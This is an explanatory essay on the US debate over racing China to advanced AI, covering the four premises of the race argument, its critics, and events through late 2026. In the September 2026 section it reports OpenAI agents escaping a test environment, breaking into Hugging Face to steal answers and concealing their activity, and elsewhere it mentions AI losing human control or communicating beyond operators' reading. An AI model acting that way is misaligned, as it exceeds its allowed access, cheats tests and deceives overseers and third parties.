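# The US foreign policy debate over racing China to advanced AI

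## The case for racing, and what its critics reject

The United States government treats the development of artificial intelligence (AI) as a race with China that the country must win. The main question in the policy debate is how much safety testing, regulation and diplomacy to give up for speed. The Trump administration, much of the AI industry and many members of Congress would give up a lot. A growing number of people in the foreign policy establishment disagree. The establishment consists of current and former officials, along with the think tanks, journals and university centres that shape mainstream US foreign policy. The dissenters object to an unrestrained race, in which reaching the most capable AI first takes priority over everything else.

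### Where AI stands, and the words for it

A frontier model is one of the most capable AI models at a given time. Building one takes compute, meaning the chips and data centres that train and run AI. The United States limits China's supply of compute through export controls on advanced chips and the tools for making them.

AI has progressed quickly. The evaluation group METR measures models by the length of the tasks they can complete with a 50% success rate, where length is the time a skilled human would need. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens et al., 2025) cited METR's estimate that this length doubled every seven months. By November 2026, METR put the doubling time at about 3.6 months, and the best public models could complete tasks of up to 27 hours, mostly in software. In a joint report of 20 November 2026, the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) described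 Chinese open-weight models, which anyone may download and modify, as close to the frontier in performance and already widely used across the American economy.

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that does most cognitive work at least as well as the most competent people. Superintelligence is AI far more capable than any human in nearly every field. In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) describe it as "perhaps as far ahead of us as we are of frogs or fieldmice". They report that many experts now expect AGI within a decade, while a few say it has already arrived.

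On 29 September 2026, President Trump signed an order making "Super Intelligence" the government's preferred term for AI of any kind (Compton, 2026, *Trump signs executive order rebranding AI as 'Super Intelligence'*). The order gave his science adviser 60 days to draft a legal definition (Stanciuc, 2026, *Trump orders US agencies to call AI 'super intelligence'*). Federal agencies were still using both terms in December (Giella, 2026, *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*). An official who promises American leadership in "super intelligence" may therefore mean AI that is smarter than humans or any AI, including a chatbot.

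Recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build more capable successors with little or no human help, links the two stages. Rendall and colleagues think its early stages are arguably already visible, because AI coding agents (programs that write and test software on their own) have taken on a crucial role in AI engineering. Giella quotes a recent warning by Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, that it is hard to imagine humanity keeping control of the process if nothing constrains it. Much of the argument for racing depends on how this process would affect a small lead.

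### How the race became official policy

The most explicit early call for a race came from the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which Congress created in 2000 to report each year on the security implications of trade with China. The first recommendation in its *2024 Report to Congress* (November 2024) was that Congress fund "a Manhattan Project-like program dedicated to racing to and acquiring" AGI. The commission wanted multiyear contracts for leading AI, cloud and data centre companies, and it wanted the secretary of defense to give AI-related goods a "DX Rating" so that the project would have national priority. All 12 commissioners voted for the report, which contained 31 other recommendations.

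The commission defined its goal, AGI, in two quite different ways. It wrote that AGI means systems "as good as or better than human capabilities across all cognitive domains", which is close to the ordinary sense. But it also wrote that these systems would surpass the sharpest human minds at every task, which is close to what most researchers call superintelligence. Its proposal to Congress could therefore mean a race towards either.

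Within days of returning to office in January 2025, Trump rescinded President Biden's order that had imposed basic safety reporting on AI companies, then told federal officials to change any policy that might inhibit AI development. In February, Vice President JD Vance warned a summit in Paris that excessive regulation could "kill a transformative industry just as it's taking off", according to Global Government Forum's *US federal government launches action plan to ‘win AI race’*.

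The White House set out the policy in full in *America's AI Action Plan* (2025), released in July of that year. Under the heading "Winning the Race", Trump called it a national security imperative to hold "unquestioned and unchallenged global technological dominance". The introduction compared the contest to the space race and stated that whoever has the largest AI ecosystem will set global standards and gain broad economic and military benefits. David Sacks, then the president's adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, argued that the country "must win the AI race" to remain the leading economic and military power, according to Crowdfund Insider's *White House Releases AI Action Plan* (2025).

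The plan has three pillars: innovation, infrastructure, and international diplomacy and security. Much of the innovation pillar is deregulation. Agencies were to find and repeal rules that unnecessarily hinder AI, review the Federal Trade Commission's earlier investigations of AI companies, and consider a state's regulatory climate before giving it AI-related funding. Congress had just removed a ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation from a large spending bill. Vivek Chilukuri of the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, interpreted the funding rule in CNAS's *Noteworthy* (2025) as an attempt to achieve a similar effect.

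Besides speed, the plan addresses adoption at length, meaning the use of AI across an economy, a government or a military, as distinct from the building of frontier models. It describes slow adoption, rather than a shortage of good models, as the current bottleneck. It also includes a promise to watch for "emerging and unforeseen risks". Abroad, the administration dropped Biden's last and broadest attempt to control who could buy advanced chips, and set out to sell American chips, models and applications to allies as a package.

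The Pentagon, which the administration has renamed the Department of War, went further than the White House. On 9 January 2026, Secretary Pete Hegseth sent senior leaders a memorandum titled *Artificial Intelligence Strategy for the Department of War*. He wrote that military AI would be a race for the foreseeable future, "and therefore speed wins". He ordered that the newest models reach the armed forces within 30 days of public release and made this a primary criterion for buying them. He listed testing, evaluation and certification among the areas where "blockers" had to be removed, and told officials to approach risk trade-offs "as if we were at war". He also gave a monthly Barrier Removal Board authority to waive any requirement not written into statute.

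Members of Congress from both parties have used the same vocabulary. Senator Ted Cruz, a Republican, said when announcing a hearing in May 2025 that America would beat China by out-innovating it, not by adopting European-style regulation. Chuck Schumer, the Democratic leader in the Senate, warned that a country that fell behind China on AI would "fall behind everywhere". The law professors Arbel and Tokson (2026) collect these statements, and similar ones from industry lobbyists, in *The AI Race Isn't Real*. Cruz drew a conclusion about regulation, but Schumer described only the stakes, and his warning is compatible with a good deal of regulation.

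Few outsiders objected to the race framing at first. In July 2025, The Hill reported that observers generally thought the administration was not overstating the intensity of the race or the importance of winning it. The administration has not softened its position since. In September 2026, Trump declared "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!", which Rendall and colleagues quote as a sign of how firmly the race narrative has taken hold.

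### The argument in four premises

Officials seldom spell the argument out. Their statements make most sense as resting on four premises, and the case for an unrestrained race needs all of them:

1. The first state to build very advanced AI gains a large and lasting advantage.
2. China is trying to get there first and would not stop if the United States did.
3. Regulation and delay cost the United States more than they cost China.
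4. Losing is worse than the risks of moving fast.

The first premise has a mild version and a strong one. The mild version is the White House's remark about standards and economic benefits. Amadori and colleagues call the strong version the "dominance doctrine", though they are cataloguing expert views and don't endorse it. The doctrine has three steps.

The case for racing begins with automated AI research. Once AI systems can do most or all of the work of improving AI, human researchers no longer limit the pace. Chips and energy might, but AI could loosen those limits too, for example by designing faster and more efficient chips. Whoever has the best AI then also improves fastest, so a gap that used to close starts to widen. The best-known statement of this view is *Situational Awareness*, a 2024 series of essays by the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner. He thought that in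 a rapid enough take-off, a lead of "mere months could be decisive".

A lead of a few months could matter a great deal if AI speeds up technological progress. Rendall and colleagues quote an estimate by William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse that AI could bring a century's worth of technological progress in a decade. At that pace, a three-month lead would equal two and a half years of progress at today's rate. This calculation assumes that both countries advance at the same speed, but on the dominance doctrine the leader advances faster, so the lead would grow.

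The next step in the argument is that better AI would bring military power. Amadori and colleagues list possibilities raised by proponents and analysts: missile defences good enough to undermine nuclear deterrence, cyberattacks that disable an enemy's means of retaliation, huge coordinated drone swarms, and automated factories that multiply production. Aschenbrenner expected armies without superintelligence to be hopelessly outclassed within years, and thought the advantage would hold even against nuclear weapons.

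Finally, the leader uses its decisive strategic advantage, a lead so large that its holder could dominate all rivals for good. It could shut down every other AI programme by force or threat, but proponents mostly hope for something gentler. Aschenbrenner imagined that, once the outcome was clear, the United States would offer China non-interference in its affairs and a share of the benefits in exchange for rules against the spread of the technology. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, has written of democracies turning superiority in AI into an "eternal 1991", a reference to the year the Soviet Union collapsed. Either approach requires the United States to be first, and the doctrine also assumes that the winner can control what it has built.

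For the second premise, proponents start from China's general ambitions. The US-China commission believes that Beijing means to displace the United States as the leading global power and to dominate key technologies, including AI. A House investigation, described in the news report *US Congressional Committee accuses China of using smuggling and industrial* (2026), found that "both governments treat leadership in AI as a national security priority" and that Beijing wants control of the whole chain from chips to applications. The premise also depends on what China would do if the United States slowed down. Proponents reason that if Chinese leaders accept the first premise, an American pause would be the best opportunity they ever get, and Washington could not know whether they were taking it without reliable means of checking what happens inside Chinese data centres. Vance warned that if America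 pauses for safety, Americans could find themselves "enslaved to P.R.C.-mediated A.I."

The third premise is that American regulation slows American companies but not their Chinese competitors. A law that makes a laboratory in California file safety reports or wait for approval would therefore shrink the American lead, and each month of delay matters more as that lead narrows. Technology lobbyists argued to Congress for the moratorium on the grounds that fifty different sets of state rules would slow companies even more. Beijing regulates AI too, but advocates of racing reply that an authoritarian government can waive its own rules overnight when it decides the stakes are high enough, whereas American companies have to deal with courts, state legislatures and liability suits.

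Hegseth stated the fourth premise as "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment." Alignment means getting an AI system to pursue the aims its makers intend, and nobody in this debate thinks current methods are perfect. His sentence is better read as a comparison of two risks than as a claim that accidents are acceptable. Moving fast raises the chance of a disaster with American AI. Moving slowly raises the chance that China gets a decisive strategic advantage, and on the first premise that loss would be permanent. Dan Hendrycks and co-authors, whom Amadori and colleagues quote, have warned that a state with such a monopoly might use AI surveillance to sustain an unshakable totalitarian regime. Supporters of racing also argue that if somebody is going to run the risk of an accident anyway, it should be the United States. American restraint would not remove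 that risk, they say, because a Chinese laboratory in a hurry could have the same accident.

The premises depend on one another. If the winner gains no lasting advantage, losing the race looks like losing a commercial market. Even if the advantage would last, the United States has time for safety tests if China is not racing at full speed.

### Racing, competing, leading and pacing

People on both sides use these words interchangeably. The difference between them is easier to see in the case of an American laboratory that finishes a new frontier model but delays its release for three months to run safety tests.

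Someone committed to an unrestrained race would see the three months as giving China an advantage, and would ask which tests the laboratory can skip. Hegseth's Barrier Removal Board exists to ask such questions inside the Pentagon.

A laboratory can slow down and still lead its Chinese rivals if it is far enough ahead. With a one-year lead, it can spend three months on tests and still be nine months ahead, but with a two-month lead, the same delay would put it a month behind. Anyone who cares about the lead therefore needs to know how large it is and what it is for before deciding whether the delay is acceptable.

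Countries and companies compete on price, reliability, trust and use as well as on raw capability. A three-month delay for testing loses a developer some customers to a rival's newer model, but it may win others, such as a hospital or an allied government that prefers a tested product. Sebastian Mallaby of the Council on Foreign Relations suggests that the contest may depend less on who builds the smartest model first than on which country puts AI to work across its economy. If so, the delay matters less than it seems to.

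Pacing means deliberately slowing the rate at which frontier models improve, without stopping development. The delayed release may not be an example of pacing. If the laboratory's engineers spend those three months using the unreleased model to write code for its successor, the public waits but frontier models keep improving as fast as before. A pacing policy would have to apply to the training of the next model. Even a committed supporter of racing could accept the delay, as long as the laboratory's own researchers could use the model during testing.

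### What the critics dispute

Most critics in the establishment want the United States to stay ahead. Arbel and Tokson write that an American lead "is worth having" and that policymakers can do much to protect it through chip design, data centres and power generation. They object that the word "race" makes a useful lead sound like an absolute priority. For prescription drugs, toxic chemicals and cars, governments weigh the benefits of technological leadership against the harms of unregulated markets, and Arbel and Tokson see no reason to exempt AI. Chilukuri thinks the country should "obviously" secure and extend its advantage, but he objects to talk of dominance. He thinks it conflicts with asking allies to build on American technology when they already worry about depending on it. Mallaby counts staying ahead of China as one of three conflicting goals, along with calming an anxious public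 and sustaining innovation.

Rendall and colleagues go further, and see three dangers in a race to AGI or superintelligence. The United States might lose it. The race might start a war, partly through a security dilemma, in which one state's defensive steps look threatening to another, whose response leaves both less safe. Or humanity might lose control of the AI, in which case it would hardly matter which country had built it. They recommend that Washington put more effort into AI safety, alone and with others, and avoid provoking a contest that everyone could lose, though they do not ask it to abandon AI development to China.

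Defenders of the administration can fairly reply that "speed at any price" is a caricature of the Action Plan, which promises to monitor risks and devotes pages to adoption. The phrase is less unfair to Hegseth's memorandum. The disagreement is over how much to sacrifice for speed, and each of the four premises, if true, means a sensible government should be willing to sacrifice more.

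## Who has questioned the race, and when

People were objecting to the idea of an AI arms race with China three years before ChatGPT appeared. In December 2019, Pascal and Hwang (2019) called the framing "both wrong and counterproductive" in *Artificial Intelligence Isn't an Arms Race*, an article in the magazine Foreign Policy. Alexander Pascal was a nonresident scholar at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a Washington think tank, and Tim Hwang had been Google's global public policy lead for AI. They were replying partly to Andrew Yang, a Democratic presidential candidate who had said in a debate that America was potentially losing the AI arms race. They also had in mind the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which had just sent Congress an interim report on China's strengths in the field.

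Pascal and Hwang could not see what it would mean for either country to "win" a race in machine learning, because its uses range from recognising objects in pictures to composing symphonies. They also thought that AI was not a strategic weapon and would, for the foreseeable future, only make drones and other existing military systems somewhat better. They still wanted the United States to lead, which for them included writing the rules for the technology and talking to rivals. They proposed official talks with China and Russia on AI in nuclear command and control, along with more joint work between Chinese and American researchers.

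Their prediction about weapons has held up poorly. By the spring of 2026, Washington was arguing about a model with an unprecedented ability to find and exploit software flaws. Most later critics ask some version of their question about the finish line, but the reason for asking has changed. In 2019 AI seemed too ordinary to race for, whereas many of today's critics think it is too dangerous.

The journalist Robert Wright questioned the race because of AI's dangers in a June 2023 Washington Post article, *To Blunt the Threat of Harm From AI* (2023), which also ran in his newsletter. Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, had just told the Senate that the technology could "go quite wrong" and proposed a federal licence for the most powerful models. Wright thought a licence fell far short. In the newsletter version, *The AI revolution calls for a foreign policy revolution* (2023), he asked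 for a change in foreign policy as large as the one that followed George Kennan's 1947 article on containing the Soviet Union, but towards engagement with the adversary.

He argued that international rules for AI would need intrusive monitoring and frequent revision, and that governments in a cold war accept neither. He therefore wanted Washington to reduce the tension with Beijing first, and to organise its foreign policy around AI rather than the rivalry. His argument did not depend on the claim that AI would kill everyone, because mass unemployment and better tools for hackers were reason enough.

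Two months later, in *AI enlightenment is dawning*, Wright was hopeful that others were starting to agree. He also wrote that his approach would require "a big demotion" for the issues that divide the two countries. That is a large concession to make in advance for a change in Beijing's behaviour that might not come, which is probably one reason so few former officials have fully agreed with him.

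### From the margins to Foreign Affairs

Max Scott, a former US diplomat who had later worked in Microsoft's Office of Responsible AI, was an early critic of the Action Plan of July 2025. He published his response in the Red Cell series of the Stimson Center, a Washington think tank. The series is named after a CIA unit set up after the attacks of 11 September 2001 to challenge the agency's assumptions.

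In *Beyond the Space Race*, Scott criticised the administration's favourite comparison, between AI and the space race. Everyone could see who was ahead in the space race from milestones such as reaching orbit or landing on the moon. But AI improves continuously, and researchers do not agree on what would count as AGI, so nobody can say where the race ends. Scott concluded that "you can't win an AI race" and that the United States would do better to build systems with and for the rest of the world. The point about milestones is a good one, but it does not refute the dominance doctrine, because a proponent of racing can accept that there is no finish line and still fear that recursive self-improvement will make a small lead grow.

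The criticism carried more weight once it came from people who had run American defence policy. Colin Kahl was under secretary of defense for policy in the Biden administration. In 2025 he and Jim Mitre of the RAND Corporation, a research institute with close ties to the Pentagon, wrote about competing with China on broader terms than a sprint. His own essay, *The Myth of the AI Race*, appeared in Foreign Affairs in January 2026 and argued that the two countries are not on the same path to AI leadership. Foreign Affairs is the journal of the Council on Foreign Relations (CFR) and close to being the foreign policy establishment's own magazine.

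Two more articles followed in the same journal. In February 2026, *The AI Divide*, by Sam Winter-Levy and Anton Leicht of Carnegie, described how the rivalry harms other countries. In April, *America and China Can Make AI Safer* (Knight and Singer, 2026) argued for the two governments working together on safety. The technology executive Alvin Wang Graylin called the belief that China would keep racing if America slowed down "complete BS" on a Council on Foreign Relations podcast, *The Myth of the AI Race, With Alvin Wang Graylin*. Wright explained why he finds the race framing self-defeating on the podcast of Lawfare, a publication on law and national security.

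### Goldstein and arms control for AI

Calls for limits on the technology itself came next. On 4 June 2026 Anthropic published a report on recursive self-improvement by Marina Favaro and Jack Clark. They wrote that Anthropic's model, Claude, produced more than 80% of the code going into the company's codebase (Fortune, 2026), and that self-improving AI might arrive before most institutions were ready. Anthropic thought slowing down would "likely be a good thing", provided that well-resourced laboratories in several countries stopped under the same conditions and could check on each other.

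Gordon Goldstein, an adjunct senior fellow at CFR who has written a book on McGeorge Bundy and the road to war in Vietnam, responded two weeks later in *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI*. He interpreted the company's proposal as arms control. He thought Anthropic was right to raise the alarm but had understated both the danger and the difficulty.

He added several dangers that the company had left out. Self-improving AI might design biological and chemical weapons that no human had thought of, or generate new cyberattacks faster than defenders could respond. AI systems might also communicate in ways their operators could not read. Some of his claims went too far. He predicted that the cycle of innovation would shrink "from months to literally seconds", yet he also quoted Anthropic's view that chips would determine the pace of progress once AI did the research.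 Training a large model takes time on many chips, even if its designer is very capable.

On the difficulty, he took four obstacles from Anthropic's report:

- Earlier arms control agreements took decades to build, and there may not be decades.
- A laboratory can hide a training run far more easily than a government can hide a missile silo, and whoever cheats may inherit the lead.
- Checks would have to cover every serious developer in the world.
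- A pause would need the cooperation of the companies that design and make chips.

The fifth was Goldstein's own. He noted that the word "China" appears nowhere in Anthropic's analysis. A global pause is impossible without Beijing, and in his view Beijing's interest in safeguards had so far been mostly an attempt to reduce the American lead. Goldstein thinks arms control is probably necessary but doubts that China, the most important party, will join. He still preferred a collective effort against steep odds to doing nothing.

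### Four motives

The critics agree that "race" is the wrong word, but on little else. Their motives are easier to see if one assumes China refuses every American offer to talk.

Former defence officials such as Kahl object that the race directs American effort at too narrow a target. They want the United States to compete more broadly, in AI adoption, alliances and military use. None of this needs Chinese consent, so they could pursue most of their programme without it.

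Wright, Graylin, Pascal and Hwang are among the advocates of restraint and dialogue, though Pascal and Hwang also wanted American superiority. These advocates believe that American behaviour partly creates the hostility that officials then cite as a reason to race. If Beijing turned down a sincere offer, that belief would look much weaker, and little of their case would remain.

Arms control specialists would continue with steps that one country can take alone and small agreements between two. They come to AI from work on nuclear weapons, on which Washington and Moscow reached agreements even at the height of the Cold War. Their oldest worry is that a machine could have a part in the decision to launch. The Arms Control Association, a Washington group that promotes such agreements, works in this tradition. This approach is smaller in scale than Goldstein's proposal, because a promise to keep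 humans in charge of nuclear weapons does not limit how capable AI may become.

A Chinese refusal would put the people most alarmed by loss of control, including Goldstein, Rendall and Rendall's colleagues, in the worst position. They think it hardly matters which country loses control, so the refusal would give them no good reason to speed up. But it would also remove the only remedy that would cover everybody.

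These motives can conflict. Someone who wants a broader competition may favour tight export controls on chips, which an advocate of dialogue would see as part of the problem. Counting all these critics as one movement against racing makes them look more united than they are.

### Jake Sullivan, on both sides

Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser from 2021 to 2025, belongs to more than one of these groups, and he was an architect of the competition. Under what people called the Sullivan doctrine, the United States tried to stay several generations ahead of China in semiconductors and AI, according to The Wire China's *Jake Sullivan on Keeping Ahead of China* (2026). The doctrine relied on a "small yard, high fence", meaning very strict controls on a short list of technologies.

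With three days left as Biden's national security adviser, Jake Sullivan called two Axios journalists to warn that the next few years would decide whether AI led to catastrophe and whether China or America prevailed. "I personally am not an AI doomer," he said in *Behind the Curtain* (2025), but he thought Trump should try to work out a global framework with Chinese leader Xi Jinping. Yet the same article reports that Biden's senior officials had privately told the journalists that every move was meant to keep China from reaching advanced AI first, and that basically nothing else mattered.

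After leaving office, Sullivan developed a position he calls managed competition. 80,000 Hours' *Inside the Biden admin’s AI Policy approach* summarises it as the view that the US and China should "compete like hell" while keeping enough guardrails to prevent a conflict. In *China and America must get serious about AI Risk*, Sullivan (2026) wrote that it would be "deeply irresponsible" for the two countries to race ahead without discussing the dangers. He wanted senior officials to meet regularly, even if they started modestly, because talks between academics and business leaders could not replace talks between governments.

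Sullivan (2026) made his fullest statement in *The Tech High Ground*, published in Foreign Affairs that spring. He rejects the idea of a race to a finish line as "misleading and counterproductive". He argues that the contest has no end date and that the country that discovers something first can still lose to one that produces it at scale and controls the materials. He sets four aims: a stronger industrial base, a military that adapts quickly enough to deter a war over Taiwan, a world that runs on American digital infrastructure, and a stable relationship with China. He calls the last of these a core pillar of the strategy and predicts catastrophe for everyone if the two powers fail to cooperate on the worst risks.

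He also tells people who think safety slows America down that they "have it backward". He argues that testing speeds things up in the end, because companies and governments hesitate to use technology they do not trust. This is convincing about adoption but much less so about training the next frontier model, which is the dominance doctrine's concern, because a laboratory can keep improving its models whether or not hospitals trust them.

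Sullivan expects a technological lead to give Washington leverage for agreements on risk, but the export controls that protect the lead also give Beijing reason to suspect that the aim is to hold China down. He admits that there is no formula for the right balance and that finding it will take trial and error.

### Those who want the lead and distrust the deal

Wright had expected better of Sullivan's former colleagues. In April 2026 he responded to news of Mythos, an Anthropic model so good at exploiting software flaws that the company had not released it. He thought the "Blob", his name for the foreign policy establishment, had deteriorated. He wrote that the atomic age had produced creative thinking about international security, and that the age of AI was having roughly the opposite effect.

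Wright (2026), in *The new Blob is even scarier than the old one*, takes much of his evidence from an episode of the podcast China Talk. The guests were Ben Buchanan, Biden's special adviser on AI, and Michael Sulmeyer, a former assistant secretary of defense for cyber policy. They discussed Mythos for the whole conversation without raising the possibility of an international agreement on AI cyberweapons. Both doubted that international norms would do much good, and Sulmeyer wondered whether it was already too late for such norms. Buchanan said Mythos had reaffirmed for him the importance of building an American lead.

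Chris McGuire, another Biden official and now a senior fellow at CFR, had drawn the same lesson in the Financial Times. He wrote that cyber security "depends on maximizing the US lead over China in AI" and called for tighter export controls. Jordan Schneider, host of China Talk, dismissed a suggestion by Jensen Huang, head of the chipmaker Nvidia, that the two countries should settle the matter by dialogue. Schneider said that states want to hack each other and that the problem was unlike a pandemic, which threatens everybody. Wright also objected to Alex Karp, chief executive of the defence contractor Palantir, which had just announced a new era of deterrence built on AI.

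Wright replied to Schneider that it is very much like a pandemic. Terrorists could get hold of an autonomous hacking system, and the damage would spread across borders. Or one of the two powers could mistake a computer failure for the start of an attack and hit back. Both could lose in either case, which is the usual reason rivals cooperate. He recalled that Richard Nixon signed a treaty limiting missile defences, deliberately leaving American missiles vulnerable, because verified restraint on both sides made each safer. Wright conceded that AI is harder, since a cyberattack often leaves no clear sign of who launched it.

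His argument about shared danger is stronger than his verdict on the establishment. He based that verdict on a small sample, a couple of podcast episodes and a newspaper article, and essays by Kahl and by Knight and Singer had already come out. But he was right that people in both parties want an American lead. Buchanan, Sulmeyer and McGuire all served a Democratic president. On this evidence, none of them wants to drop safety for speed, and it would be unfair to group them with Hegseth. They expect more from an American lead than from an agreement.

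Others reject agreements on principle. Michaela Dodge of the National Institute for Public Policy, a think tank that works mostly on nuclear deterrence, and Michael Hochberg, a physicist who has founded several semiconductor companies, published *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake* in July 2026. Sean Durns, a foreign affairs analyst, gave three reasons for the same conclusion in the Washington Examiner article *No to an AI armistice with China*. First, he argued, Beijing has lied about matters from Covid-19 to spy balloons. Second, the Soviet Union broke several arms agreements, and American politicians who had supported them were slow to admit it. Third, Washington would probably fail to catch China cheating, because China broke up much of the American spy network on its territory about 15 years ago. The third is the most serious, because it would hold even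 if American politicians were honest about violations.

Government officials used less careful language. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in June 2026 that America's "biggest risk" on AI was China getting ahead. Two days later Brian Mast, who chairs the House Foreign Affairs Committee, called America the superhero and China the supervillain of the contest, according to an article on Senator Jim Banks's website, *US is ‘superhero’, China ‘supervillain’ in global AI contest* (2026).

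### September 2026

An accident at OpenAI brought the argument to the front pages. In the summer of 2026, a group of the company's AI agents escaped their closed environment during a test of hacking skill and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models, to steal the answers. Hugging Face contained the intrusion by itself and went to the police, days before OpenAI connected the activity to its testing, according to Fortune (2026).

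Connor Martin, a CFR fellow and former deputy director of the Treasury's office for screening foreign investment, thinks the incident changed the mood because the agents had organised themselves and concealed what they were doing. He gives two more causes in *Why AI’s Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint*. Anthropic had reported that users in unnamed countries were trying to use Claude for research that could help build biological weapons. Warnings were also accumulating while more of the public was discovering how capable the models were.

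Employees of the AI laboratories spoke out before their employers did. In July, staff at the leading laboratories asked Washington to help build tools to slow AI development, and by mid-September a statement making that request had nearly 1,400 signatures. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) reported that on 6 September Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, wrote that "racing forward at all costs seems absurd" to anyone who has grasped the stakes. Two days later Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, announced that he was leaving. He warned that AI could kill all of humanity by the end of the decade, and Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science there, echoed the warning.

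On Saturday 12 September, Anthropic's Dario Amodei published an essay calling on the industry to pace frontier AI development, with independent evaluators inside each company to check compliance. Leaders at OpenAI, Google and xAI agreed within 24 hours. OpenAI's Sam Altman added that safety concerns would delay the company's public offering.

Martin explains this sudden agreement as a way out of a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side would like everyone to hold back but loses by holding back alone. A public call to slow down together does a company little harm if its rivals make the same call. The agreement was also limited. Anton Leicht of Carnegie noted that the rest of the industry had said little of substance about Amodei's plan, and that if even one major developer refused, the risk could remain almost as large. His exchange with a colleague, Leicht and Singer (2026), *What Would Need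 to Happen to Slow AI Development?*, came out on 15 September.

Trump replied on the Sunday, at his golf resort in Doonbeg, Ireland. He told reporters that the United States was ahead of China and "I want to keep it that way." He conceded that "we can put guardrails" but gave no examples, and he blamed the alarm on unnamed "negative forces" (Superville and Tang, 2026, *Trump downplays the need to check AI development*). NPR's *Trump downplays calls for AI slowdown* (2026) reports that he called the warnings exaggerated. He also suggested that winning would help with the risks, which is the fourth premise of the case for racing, but he offered no new support for it.

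His allies repeated the point over the following days. Mike Johnson, the speaker of the House, said that America would lose its edge over China under a moratorium and that AI companies could regulate themselves. The companies themselves had just asked for outside help. Bessent wanted laboratories to be accountable for what they build, but insisted that America stay ahead. In *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown* (2026), Bhagyashree Garekar judged that Congress was too divided to pass significant safety legislation before a major incident.

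China's foreign ministry also rejected Amodei's appeal, calling it "fearmongering". Chinese experts told the Global Times, a state newspaper, that the Americans who wanted to slow down and those who refused to stop both aimed to contain China. Qi (2026), in *US AI ‘slow down vs no moratorium’ is not real conflict*, added that Amodei's letter was designed to protect the American lead. Scott Singer of Carnegie expects this attitude to soften once Chinese companies see dangerous behaviour in their own models, but the ministry's first reaction does not support his forecast.

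Think tanks responded within days, and most avoided taking sides. The Atlantic Council published its experts' reactions in *What the proposed AI slowdown means for the US, China, and humanity* (2026) and followed on 14 September with *Don’t count on Trump and Xi to slow down AI* (2026). The second article's full headline added that readers shouldn't count the two leaders out either, because fear of catastrophe had put AI at the top of the agenda for their coming meeting. The Center for American Progress, which is close to the Democratic Party, went further the same day in *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026).

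At CFR, Martin favoured pacing over a pause. He said the industry believes that someone will eventually build whatever can be built, and that if so, an indefinite pause is impractical. But he doubted that the companies' incentives would let them follow through on pacing. AI investment could account for up to 2.5% of American GDP in 2027, and AI shares had already fallen on the news. A week later, Brookings released a podcast titled *Can we slow down AI without losing to China?* (2026), which is probably the question most of the establishment was asking. Its experts also discussed whether existential fears were drawing attention away from more immediate threats.

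At Harvard on 5 October, Sullivan put the American lead at about six months and said the most important race might be "avoiding a race to the bottom". He did not think China was ready for an agreement on pacing, but he was sure some diplomacy would have to come. Ylli Bajraktari, who spoke alongside him, had led the national security commission that Pascal and Hwang were answering in 2019. Bajraktari described the race as increasingly "neck and neck" and wanted a more aggressive effort to build a common set of technologies with allies, according to The Harvard Crimson's *Jake Sullivan, Ylli Bajraktari Warn of Narrowing Gap in AI Development* (2026).

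### Changed minds or new voices?

It would be important to know whether people who once supported racing have changed their minds. Such changes would be evidence that the arguments or events are persuasive, whereas new criticism from people who were already worried shows only that it has become easier to voice the worry publicly.

Of those who have questioned the race, the laboratory heads seem most likely to have changed their minds, because their industry did a lot to create the race narrative. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* describes how technology companies promoted it in newspaper advertisements, white papers and congressional hearings, and used it to argue for lighter regulation. Four rival companies called for a slowdown in one weekend, which had not happened before.

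However, most of the individuals had been worried for years. The Future of Life Institute's *Statement* (2026) recalls that Elon Musk, who runs xAI, signed an open letter in March 2023 calling for a pause in giant AI experiments. Altman said early that year that the worst case was "lights out for all of us". Anthropic had already made much of Amodei's argument in June. A slower pace also did not mean giving up the lead, which Amodei had earlier hoped democracies would keep. These executives seem to have changed their minds about how fast to go, or about whether they could risk sharing their views on it, more than about who should lead.

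Foreign policy people show even less sign of having changed their minds. Goldstein had already written about the danger and called for "unprecedented cooperation" in an earlier CFR article, *Artificial Intelligence Is Facing a Crisis of Control*. Martin says the misuse Anthropic reported is exactly what he worried about in government. Sullivan has shifted somewhat. He left office talking about which country would prevail, and by 2026 he was telling Americans that the contest had no finish line. But he was already urging talks with Xi in January 2025, and he has never stopped wanting the US to lead. After Mythos, Buchanan and McGuire wanted the US to have a larger lead.

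The administration's position shifted slightly before September. In June 2026, Trump signed an order setting up a voluntary process for companies to share new models with the government before release. The Week's *Can we really put the brakes on AI development?* quotes Politico calling the order a "sea change" in Washington's willingness to oversee AI, and The Atlantic calling it "relatively toothless". Both could be right, because the administration had wanted so little oversight a year earlier that even a weak order could be a large change.

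The growth in criticism therefore comes more from new critics than from people changing their minds, though the evidence is patchy. CFR and Carnegie publish individual authors and take no institutional positions, so a run of sceptical articles reflects what editors find interesting as much as what members believe. A survey of the same officials and scholars, using the same questions before and after the summer of 2026, would be far better evidence.

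## Whether the first to advanced AI gains a lasting advantage

The case for racing is strongest if one country can get so far ahead in AI that the other never catches up. Dmitri Alperovitch, founder of the think tank Silverado Policy Accelerator, told a hearing in April 2026 that the side with the strongest models and data centres would probably win the century as well as the race, according to AEI's *AI Competition with China Continues to Heat Up*. Many critics of racing expect any lead to be much smaller and shorter.

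### What would make a lead decisive

The philosopher Nick Bostrom coined the term "decisive strategic advantage" in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. He meant technological and other advantages sufficient for whoever holds them to achieve "complete world domination". Mateusz, a researcher writing for the think tank Convergence Analysis, points out that being much more powerful than an opponent is not enough. The United States was far stronger than its enemies in Vietnam, Afghanistan and Iraq and still could not impose the governments it wanted.

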